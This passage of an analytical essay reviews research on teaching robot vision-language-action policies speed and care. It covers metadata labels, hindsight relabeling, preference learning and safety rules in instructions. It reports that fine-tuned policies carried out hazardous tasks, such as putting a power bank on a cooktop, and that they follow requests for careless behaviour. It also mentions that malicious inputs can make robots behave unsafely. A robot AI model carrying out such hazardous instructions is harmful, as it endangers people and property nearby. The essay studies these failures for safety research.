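- Overall quality is a score from 1 to 5 that a person assigns, with 5 the best.
- The mistake label records whether the robot made a mistake in a given stretch of the episode, such as missing a grasp or doing the wrong subtask. People also assign this one, and only coarsely.

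The paper's example prompt for peeling vegetables includes "Speed: 8000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false." At 50 steps a second, 8,000 steps last 160 seconds. Each 500-step bin covers ten seconds, which is fine enough for peeling but coarse for short tasks. A six-second glass carry and a 14-second one would both get the label "500". The speed label also describes the whole episode, so an episode in which the operator hesitates over the grasp and then rushes the carry can get the same label as one in which the operator moves steadily throughout.

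During training, the software leaves out all the metadata from 15% of examples, and also leaves out each label separately with a probability of 5%. The policy therefore learns to work with any subset of the labels, including none. If these omissions are independent, about 73% of examples keep all three labels.

Because the policy can run both with and without labels, the developers can also amplify a request. The technique is called classifier-free guidance. At each step from noise towards an action chunk, the software computes the direction $g_{\text{label}}$ that the policy gives with the metadata and the direction $g_{\text{none}}$ that it gives without, and then follows

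$$g_{\text{label}} + \beta\,\left(g_{\text{label}} - g_{\text{none}}\right)$$

with $\beta$ set to 1.3, 1.7 or 2.2. Roughly speaking, this multiplies the probability of each action by $(p_{\text{label}}/p_{\text{none}})^{\beta}$. Suppose that a request for a short episode raises the share of fast carries only from 20% to 60%, because the policy follows the label imperfectly. With $\beta = 1.7$, fast carries get a weight of $0.6 \times 3^{1.7} \approx 3.88$ and slow ones $0.4 \times 0.5^{1.7} \approx 0.12$, so about 97% of carries would be fast. Guidance can thus make a weak tendency nearly certain, whether the tendency is towards haste or towards care.

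Ai and colleagues tested what the labels contribute by training a version of π0.7 without metadata and comparing it with the full model on folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. The full model did better on every task, and the gap was widest in successes per hour.

A second experiment compares labelling with deletion more directly. The researchers rated human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and fold quality. They trained eight models from scratch, using the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the data and all of it, each with and without metadata. Adding the poorer episodes could make the policy worse without metadata, but with metadata the policy kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality fell. The paper shows both results in charts and gives no percentages in its text, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

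The tests have little to do with care. A laundry item counts as a success if the robot folds it and stacks it properly, and an espresso counts if the robot completes the steps in order. Only the box task has a criterion for harm, which is that the finished box must have no "major damage".

### Default settings as value choices

When π0.7 runs, its developers set the quality label to 5, the mistake label to "false", and the speed label to the 15th percentile of episode length for the task. This speed setting is meant to make the robot finish faster than about 85% of the recorded episodes.

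Ai and colleagues note that faster episodes are often better, for example because they contain fewer mistakes. This is plausible, since an operator who drops a shirt has to pick it up again. But the fastest episodes aren't necessarily the most careful, and in the glass example they are the least careful. When the 100 carries are sorted by duration, the 15th takes two seconds. The default would therefore specify the behavior of the fastest fifth of the episodes, and a policy that followed it would spill 10% of the time instead of 2.8%.

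The other two labels may not prevent this. Of the 20 fast carries, 18 end without a spill, and a rater who judges by the result could give those 18 a quality of 5 and label them as free of mistakes. Lowering every fast carry to a 3 would create a different problem, because the default would then combine a short duration with a quality of 5, which no recorded episode has.

The method does not require the 15th percentile. A developer could use that setting for laundry and ask for the median, or something slower, when the robot carries glass. But Ai and colleagues list no labels for force, gentleness or risk to people. Raters may give a rough landing a lower score, but the paper describes the score only as "task execution quality". The researchers also report no test in which they asked for a slow run, so it is unclear how well π0.7 would slow down on request.

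*Dynin-Robotics* (2026) describes a VLA with a similar arrangement. Its labels cover the jerkiness of the motion, the number of steps in the episode and whether the attempt succeeded. By default, the software requests a jerk value of 300 and a length of 200 steps. The jerk value is in normalized units, so a user can't tell from the number how gentle 300 is.

### Scores that a formula computes

Human ratings are expensive and can be inconsistent. Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*, replace them with formulas. Their Quality-Controllable Policy learns in a loop:

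1. A formula scores every successful demonstration on the quality the developer cares about. For speed, the score can simply be 1 divided by the number of steps.
2. Software ranks the demonstrations by score and splits them into four groups of equal size, labelled 0 to 3.
3. The policy trains on all of them, with the label as an extra input. For a VLA, the label is text in the prompt, such as "quality level: 3".
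4. The robot attempts the task with level 3 requested. Successful rollouts join the dataset.
5. The software scores the new rollouts by what the robot actually did, regroups the whole dataset, and trains a new policy from the original starting weights.

The regrouping changes what the levels mean. Suppose eight operators carry a glass across a table in 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 seconds. The first round adds four successful rollouts that take 3, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 seconds, and the second adds four that take 2.5, 3.2, 3.8 and 4.2 seconds.

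| Dataset | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 | Level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 4–5 s | 6–7 s | 8–9 s | 10–11 s |
| After round 1 | 3–4 s | 4.5–5.5 s | 6–8 s | 9–11 s |
| After round 2 | 2.5–3.5 s | 3.8–4.5 s | 5–7 s | 8–11 s |

The fastest operator's carry is labelled level 3 at first but level 2 by the end. A customer who left the robot on level 3 would therefore get faster movement after each update without changing the setting. Level 0, the slowest, has also drifted and now includes eight-second carries. Because levels only rank speed within the current dataset, a limit that protects people would have to be set in metres per second.

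In simulation, the policies followed these requests well. On the robomimic task of placing a nut on a rod, the first policy took an average of 194 steps at level 3 and 308 at level 0, or roughly 10 and 15 seconds. Higher levels remained faster in every later round.

The loop also produced behaviour outside the first policy's range. In one test of smoothness, Kang and colleagues ran the first policy 1,800 times without retraining it. Its smoothest successful run was jerkier than three quarters of the successful runs after five rounds of retraining.

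However, the policy failed more often when asked for extreme speed. With four groups, the final policy placed the nut in 70% of runs and took 139 steps. With 32 groups, so that the top level covered only the fastest 3% of the data, it took 112 steps but succeeded in 28% of runs. Kang and colleagues' claim that their method overcomes the conflict between quality and success seems too strong, because in their main comparison on this task a reinforcement learning method succeeded more often than theirs (96% against 82%) but moved more slowly (163 steps against 120).

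### Cans on a conveyor and wine glasses on a tray

Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 on two real tasks that call for opposite behaviour. In the first, the robot had to grasp cans as they passed on a conveyor belt, one every three seconds. The score was the speed of the robot's hand. The final policy moved at 258 millimetres a second and grasped 13.0 cans a minute, compared with 189 millimetres a second and 8.2 cans a minute for plain behaviour cloning. Since 20 cans arrived each minute, the final policy caught 65% of them and behaviour cloning caught 41%.

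The operators had moved at 174 millimetres a second. The final policy learned from them but moved about one and a half times as fast, which gave its arm roughly 2.2 times the kinetic energy. The results for this task cover speed and throughput, but not grip force or how close the arm came to anything else.

In the second task, the robot carried a tray of wine glasses from one table to another and was scored on how level it kept the tray. Human operators succeeded in only 50 of 382 attempts, and the researchers trained on those 50. The average tilt fell from 3.8 degrees with plain behaviour cloning to 2.8 degrees with the final policy, and the success rate rose over the rounds from 30.7% to 42.0%.

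This is a gain in care on a physical robot, learned from demonstrations by operators who usually failed. But the robot still failed in more than half of its runs, and the tilt figures cover only the successful ones. The score also measures only part of what care involves. A tray can stay level and still stop so abruptly that a glass falls over, and because the score averages tilt over the whole run, a brief lurch may barely change it.

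A developer could write a formula for landing speed or distance from people in the same way. Force would be harder because this method, unlike CUPID, has to score the original demonstrations as well as the rollouts. The operators' robots would therefore have needed force sensors too.

The policy also needs a way to act on the label. If it can only open or close its gripper, it cannot adjust its force when an instruction says "gentle". *Tacinf* (2026), a paper on touch sensing for robots, used instructions with words such as "gentle" and "firm". One version of the policy gripped with almost the same force for both, 35.8 newtons for "firm" and 34.6 for "gentle". The grip changed with the wording only when the policy was trained to predict a continuous force target.

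### Preferences on axes that people name

No simple formula measures whether a robot served toast hygienically. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) therefore adapt the human comparisons used in preference tuning. An annotator watches videos of two complete runs side by side, names the axes that matter to her, such as speed or carefulness, and chooses the better run on each axis rather than overall.

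Comparing runs on each quality separately avoids some hard choices. In one run, the robot might pick up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, and in another it might use the spatula but drop the toast. Annotators may disagree about which run is better overall but agree that the first is better at not dropping things and the second is more hygienic.

A vision-language model learns from these choices to give each run $\tau$ a score $r(\tau \mid l)$ on each axis $l$. The model assumes that an annotator prefers run $i$ to run $j$ on that axis with probability

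$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(\tau_i \mid l)\,-\,r(\tau_j \mid l)\right)}}$$

so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of one point means 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices likely.

The researchers then turn the scores into labels by rescaling them, so that 0 is the average run and 1 is one standard deviation better, and adding them to the policy's prompt. One example for the toast task contains "speed: 0.5" and "hygiene: -2.1". At run time, the developer asks for high scores. The robot's new runs go back to the annotators, and the cycle repeats.

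This gives robot training the comparisons that behaviour cloning lacks, so annotators can mark a rough placement as worse. But the last step is still imitation with labels, so the policy can only reproduce or combine behaviours in its data. Annotators also judge from video, which rarely shows how hard a gripper squeezes.

Torne and colleagues report that their method's average task success was 38 percentage points higher than the next-best method's. They tested each method on four real-robot tasks, with 20 runs per task.

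| Task | Named axes | Cloning with successful rollouts added |
|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 94% | 65% |
| Plate toast | 70% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 25% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 37% |

The cloned policy's 29% on the fourth task is about chance level, since the task has three bowls and the policy's prompt contains no scores to indicate which one to use. Over the other three tasks, the gain is 33 points.

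None of these figures measures care separately. The researchers say that policies trained on success alone often dropped the plates instead of placing them carefully, but give no count of the drops. The closest measurement comes from a simulated task in which dropping either of two objects counts as a failure. The policy with named axes succeeded in 84% of runs, and one that learned from the same number of overall preferences succeeded in 79%. Given the reported margins of error, this difference could be chance. Cloning with successful rollouts added succeeded in only 9%, so most of the gain came from using preferences, whether or not the axes were named.

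Someone also has to turn the annotators' words into a fixed set of inputs. For the toast task, annotators used 41 different labels, but the policy's prompt has five. For the table-setting task, annotators compared carefulness and damage, among other qualities, but the paper's example prompt includes only the placement of four kinds of item and the formality of the setting. A user couldn't ask for carefulness with that prompt.

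In another simulated experiment, operators placed a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. When the researchers combined requests for speed and the right peg, the policy finished in about 253 steps, compared with 348 for plain cloning. This is useful for a developer who wants speed, but if the operators had slowed down on the right because something fragile stood there, the request would also have removed their caution.

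### Labelling compared with deletion

In the real-robot tests of the Quality-Controllable Policy, Kang and colleagues also trained policies on only the best 20% of the successful data. On the conveyor, throughput fell over the rounds from 8.3 to 6.3 cans a minute, which was lower than with plain behaviour cloning. With the wine glasses, the filtered policy improved, then got worse. They suggest that filtering removed examples of situations the robot still had to handle. The best 20% of the original wine demonstrations is only ten episodes, so a milder filter might have done better.

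Labelling doesn't always work better than filtering. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) compared labelling, filtering and giving better episodes more weight on three VLAs. Compared with plain behaviour cloning, labelling raised average success by a relative 74% for SmolVLA, 8% for X-VLA and 1% for π0.5. But for X-VLA, filtering outperformed labelling in all four matched comparisons. The best method apparently depends on the model, and these results measure success rather than gentleness.

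The evidence is also mixed on whether to keep failures. Ai and colleagues include failed episodes in π0.7's training. Kang and colleagues tried adding failed rollouts as low-quality data, found that performance suffered, and left them out. One possible reason for the difference is that π0.7's mistake label marks the stretch where something went wrong, so the policy can still learn from the rest of the episode. Neither group tested this explanation.

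The range of conduct in the data limits both approaches. If every operator slams the glass down, the software will still label the gentlest quarter of the episodes level 3, even though the glass is slammed in those too. For speed, a developer can create the missing range, as *TempoVLA* does by re-timing demonstrations. Turning a recording of a hard grip into a gentle one is harder, because nobody knows whether the object would have slipped under a lighter grip.

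### Who sets the request

Labels make the trade-off between speed and care visible. In an ordinary cloned policy, the norm is spread over thousands of recordings, whereas a regulator, a customer or a colleague can read and dispute a setting such as "15th percentile". The setting is also easy to change, so a hospital and a warehouse could run the same policy at different speeds without collecting new data.

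The same flexibility lets users request careless behaviour. The Quality-Controllable Policy followed requests for its lowest level as well as its highest, and in another test it lifted its hand high or low as asked. These requests were harmless, but a policy that has learned to distinguish careful runs from careless ones could presumably follow "carefulness: -2" too. A warehouse manager with a quota has a reason to raise the speed, and the people who work beside the robot may have no say in it.

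The change can happen by accident. π0.7 was trained without any metadata 15% of the time, so it will still run if a software fault drops the labels from the prompt. An ideal imitator would then reproduce the full mixture of behavior in its data, including the fast carries.

A developer can combine the two approaches by deleting demonstrations of behaviour that nobody should be able to request, such as handing over a knife blade-first, and labelling the rest. Software outside the policy can restrict which label values a user may set and prevent the policy from running until they are set. Deletion would still not rule out every dangerous request. The two-peg experiment suggests that a policy could combine speed it learned in an empty room with a reach towards a person that operators only demonstrated slowly.

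## Whether instructions and language pretraining override demonstrated habits

People can tell a robot how to behave in ordinary language as well as with metadata labels. A VLA's backbone learned from text and images in which stoves are hot, knives are sharp and people handle glass gently. It may have already learned norms about harm and care, in which case operators wouldn't need to demonstrate them.

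This hypothesis conflates three abilities, though a robot could have any of them without the others. The first is recognizing a hazard, such as being able to say in words that putting a power bank on a hot stove could start a fire. The second is declining the task, which means leaving the power bank off the stove when told to put it there. The third is moving carefully even when the task is fine. For example, a robot carrying a knife past someone to a drawer should slow down and point the blade away from them.

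### Instructions that contradict the data

If operators always do the same thing in a given scene, a policy can predict their actions from the image alone and may learn to ignore the instruction. Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could overcome this with two reversed tasks. In its training data, clearing a table meant putting trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate bin. In the test, π0.7 was told to do the opposite with seven dishes or utensils and five pieces of trash. The second task was to move a plate of frozen food from the microwave to the fridge, though the researchers had only collected data of food being moved from the fridge to the microwave.

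π0.7 did much better on both tasks than the earlier models π0.5 and π0.6, which struggled. The paper gives the scores only in a chart. On the fridge task, π0.7 needed help from a second model, which generates images of how the scene should look a few seconds later. That model started from an image generator pretrained on web data, so web knowledge apparently can help a robot act against its habits. But a picture of a plate in the fridge shows where the plate should go and says little about how hard the robot may set it down.

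The reversed tasks therefore test whether an instruction can change the robot's goal, but not whether it can change how the robot carries out a task. The robot may also have learned the separate movements elsewhere in the dataset, since Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure which behaviors are missing from such a large one.

A harmful instruction can override a good demonstrated habit as easily as a good instruction can correct a harmful one. For example, the scoring rules give π0.7 a point for every plate, cup, bowl or utensil it puts in the trash. In a real kitchen, this would destroy someone's property, and the model that follows instructions best would do the most damage.

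Other recent policies still rely heavily on the scene. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) corrupted the instructions given to four policies, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and measured how often they still completed the original task. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered success for all four. Replacing only the nouns usually had a smaller effect, and for π0.5 and GR00T the effect was limited on three of the four groups of LIBERO tasks. The robots often did the task that fit the scene, even though the instruction named something else. The effect was larger on the fourth group, LIBERO-Goal, where different tasks share the same scene, so the image alone isn't enough to identify the task.

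### Recognizing hazards in words

Cui and colleagues tested hazard recognition in the part of LIBERO-Safety that involves no movement. Two models built for robotics had to decide from a still image and an instruction whether the action was safe. The table shows how often they refused hazardous instructions.

| Model | Openly malicious | Physical hazard | Subtle trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboBrain2.0 | 80% | 40% | 20% |
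| RynnBrain-CoP | 56% | 72% | 36% |

RoboBrain2.0 refused less often as the hazards became subtler. RynnBrain-CoP did better on the two harder levels, which Cui and colleagues attribute to its explicit reasoning, though the models differ in other ways. Each level has only five tasks, with ten trials per task. RoboBrain2.0's scores of 80%, 40% and 20% are what a model would get by always refusing four, two and one of the five tasks, so a single task could shift the result by 20 points. The measure counts only hazardous instructions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

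These models judge a scene in words and don't control a moving robot. A model that can't recognize a hazard when asked directly is unlikely to make a robot avoid it, but a correct answer doesn't show that the robot would avoid it.

Even without robot training, a model's refusals can depend on the kind of output requested. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared harmful requests to answer a question with harmful requests to locate an object in an image, which is closer to what a robot does before it reaches for something. On one set of requests, the refusal rate was 78.0% for questions and 9.7% for locating objects. Additional safety training raised the rate for locating objects to 96.5%, so training can close the gap, at least for the kinds of harm it covers.

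After that training, the model refused 97.2% of locating requests that targeted people, but only 64.0% of those that targeted property and 59.0% of those that targeted the robot. Teleoperated demonstrations are probably biased the other way, towards protecting equipment. The two sources of norms might complement each other if the norms expressed in words affected the robot's movements.

### Declining a task after robot training

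Robot training could weaken a backbone's tendency to refuse. Chat models usually learn to refuse late in tuning, but a VLA is trained on robot demonstrations after its backbone has been trained. Li and colleagues describe preference tuning as a possible further stage, but note that feedback from physical rollouts is expensive and that unsafe exploration has physical consequences.

The closest evidence is *HazardArena*, in which Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of simulated tasks that require the same movements but differ in whether the outcome is dangerous. In one pair, the robot inserts an object into either a harmless slot or a power socket. In another, it puts a power bank on either a tray or a cooktop. They fine-tuned four VLAs on demonstrations of the safe versions only.

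As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones. The researchers then tested π0 on a real robot arm with five pairs of tasks. It completed the safe versions in 46.0% of runs and the unsafe versions in 39.6%, or about 86% as often. The similar rates suggest that most of its failures on the unsafe versions came from clumsiness rather than refusal. The backbone's knowledge did little to stop π0 from following the unfamiliar, unsafe instructions, and may well have helped it carry them out.

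This result has at least two explanations. Robot training may have erased the backbone's tendency to refuse, or the tendency may have survived without affecting the arm. The second is plausible because an ordinary VLA has to output a motion at every step, and demonstrations of safe tasks don't include a motion for refusing. Researchers could test this by checking whether the backbone refuses the same tasks in text before and after robot training. Chen and colleagues measured what the robot did, and direct tests of whether verbal refusals survive robot training are hard to find.

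Some training recipes might preserve more of the backbone's behavior. In π0.7, the training signal from the action expert doesn't reach the backbone, and the data include text-only material and questions about images. The backbone still learns to predict robot actions in a separate, coded form. Ai and colleagues present these choices as ways to make the model more capable, and they don't report testing whether it refuses harmful instructions.

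Chen and colleagues also tried adding demonstrations of refusal. A motion planner generated episodes in which the robot receives a hazardous instruction, starts to approach, and returns to a safe position before doing any harm. Mixing these in equal numbers with the safe demonstrations cut the rate of completed hazardous tasks to 0.4%. But when the safe and unsafe versions looked or sounded alike, the policy tended to rely on superficial cues. This method teaches refusal as another demonstrated habit, so it doesn't support the idea that the backbone can supply the norm by itself.

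Their other remedy was to leave the policy unchanged and have a separate vision-language model check the scene and instruction about every 20 steps. If the model judges the action unsafe, the robot holds still. This lets a judgment made in words stop the arm without retraining, but the robot can still act on hazards the checker misses. A checker with RoboBrain2.0's refusal rates would let through four in five of the subtlest hazardous instructions. Studies have also found that malicious inputs can make robots controlled by such models behave unsafely.

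### Adding a safety rule to the instruction

A developer could also state the norm explicitly. Peng and colleagues tested this in ManiGuard by training separate versions of three policies, with instructions that contained no rule, the rule in plain words, or the rule in formal logic. They used two of the task families, Jar (closing a jar before lifting it) and Stack (taking a stack apart without toppling or dropping anything). The table gives the share of engaged rollouts that broke no rule.

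| Policy | Jar: no rule | Jar: plain words | Jar: logic | Stack: no rule | Stack: plain words | Stack: logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 61.0% | 73.5% | 69.2% | 69.7% | 61.5% | 62.7% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 51.4% | 64.0% | 56.6% | 38.3% | 31.3% | 40.5% |
| SmolVLA | 30.3% | 41.6% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 24.6% | 19.2% |

Stating the rule in plain words made all three policies safer on Jar, by 11 to 13 percentage points. On Stack, it made π0.5 and GR00T less safe and SmolVLA slightly safer. Peng and colleagues suggest that this fits a "competence envelope", which presumably means that a stated rule helps only when the policy can already do the task reasonably well. They caution that Jar and Stack differ in more than task length.

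The rules also differ in what they specify. "Close the jar before lifting it" names an action and when to do it, so a policy could treat it as one more step of the task, whereas "Don't topple anything" doesn't specify how to move. On this reading, language helps with the order of actions but does little for the skill of moving steadily, though two families are too few to tell.

The results for a single policy could also be due to chance. Each policy attempted each of the 26 Jar tasks three times. Even if π0.5 engaged in every run, its gain on Jar would be about ten runs out of 78, and its loss on Stack would be about seven out of 84. The gain on Jar is more convincing because all three policies show it.

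The experiment doesn't show what happens when someone adds a rule to a robot that is already trained, because Peng and colleagues tested each version with the format used in its training. The demonstrations were also the same in every condition, and all of them obeyed the rule. Behavior cloning therefore gave the policy no examples in which a different rule went with different behavior, and the policy could have imitated the demonstrations just as well while ignoring the sentence. A stricter test would change the rule at run time, as the reversed tasks changed the goal, and check whether the robot's behavior changed too.

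Small changes in wording can affect a VLA's behavior more than they should. When Peng and colleagues replaced verbs and prepositions with synonyms, SmolVLA lost nearly all its safe successes, although it had few to begin with. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) exploits this sensitivity by searching for changes in wording that make an unmodified VLA behave as desired, then training a second model to supply them while the robot works. The usefulness of this search suggests that users can't assume a VLA will respond to an instruction as a person would.

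### What "gently" does to force and speed

Words about manner pose a similar problem because they rarely appear in the instructions attached to demonstrations. *Tactile-VLA* (2025) measured the force that robots applied when instructions included words such as "softly" and "hard". For two versions of π0, the force did not correlate with the wording.

The paper's own policy, which uses touch sensing, did respond to force words. Its developers trained it to plug in a USB connector with instructions that included "softly" and "hard". It then applied 0.75 newtons for "gently" and 1.98 for "firmly", although neither word had appeared in its training instructions. The difference carried over to plugging in a charger, a task whose demonstrations had no force words, where the policy applied 4.68 newtons for "softly" and 9.13 for "hard". The backbone's knowledge of language probably helped the policy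 extend the words to new cases, but only after some demonstrations had linked words to forces.

The amount of force such words mean also depends on the task. "Softly" with the charger meant more than twice the force of "firmly" with the USB connector, presumably because a charger is harder to plug in. A force limit meant to protect a finger therefore has to be set in newtons.

In *Tabero* (2026), which also trained a policy with touch and force data, the policy applied an average contact force of 32.4 newtons for "firmly" or "tightly" and 3.7 for "gently" or "softly". Its success rate fell from 86% to 52% with the gentle wording. It distinguished less between two words it hadn't seen in training, applying 14.5 newtons for "lightly" and 18.1 for "forcefully". The paper describes these forces as matching the words' meanings, and they are in the right order, but a user who said "lightly" instead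 of "gently" would get about four times the force.

There is less evidence on words for speed. *TempoBridge* (2026), which presents a method for controlling pace through language, argues that VLAs don't expose speed and caution as settings a user can control, even though the backbone plausibly already represents the concepts. *TempoVLA* avoids the problem by giving the policy a number, where 1 is the default pace and lower numbers are slower. A person or another model still has to choose the number for "carefully". Using one low number for the whole task would also slow the robot everywhere, while a careful person might slow down only near the glass.

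In all these tests, the instructions specify how the robot should move. For the backbone to replace careful demonstrations, the robot would also have to slow down without being told, because it recognized that it was carrying a knife. To test this, researchers could adapt HazardArena's pairs so that both versions are acceptable tasks, such as carrying a sealed bottle and carrying open wine, and compare the robot's speed and force. Chen and colleagues measured how far the robot got towards completing each task, which doesn't show whether it moved differently when the task was riskier.
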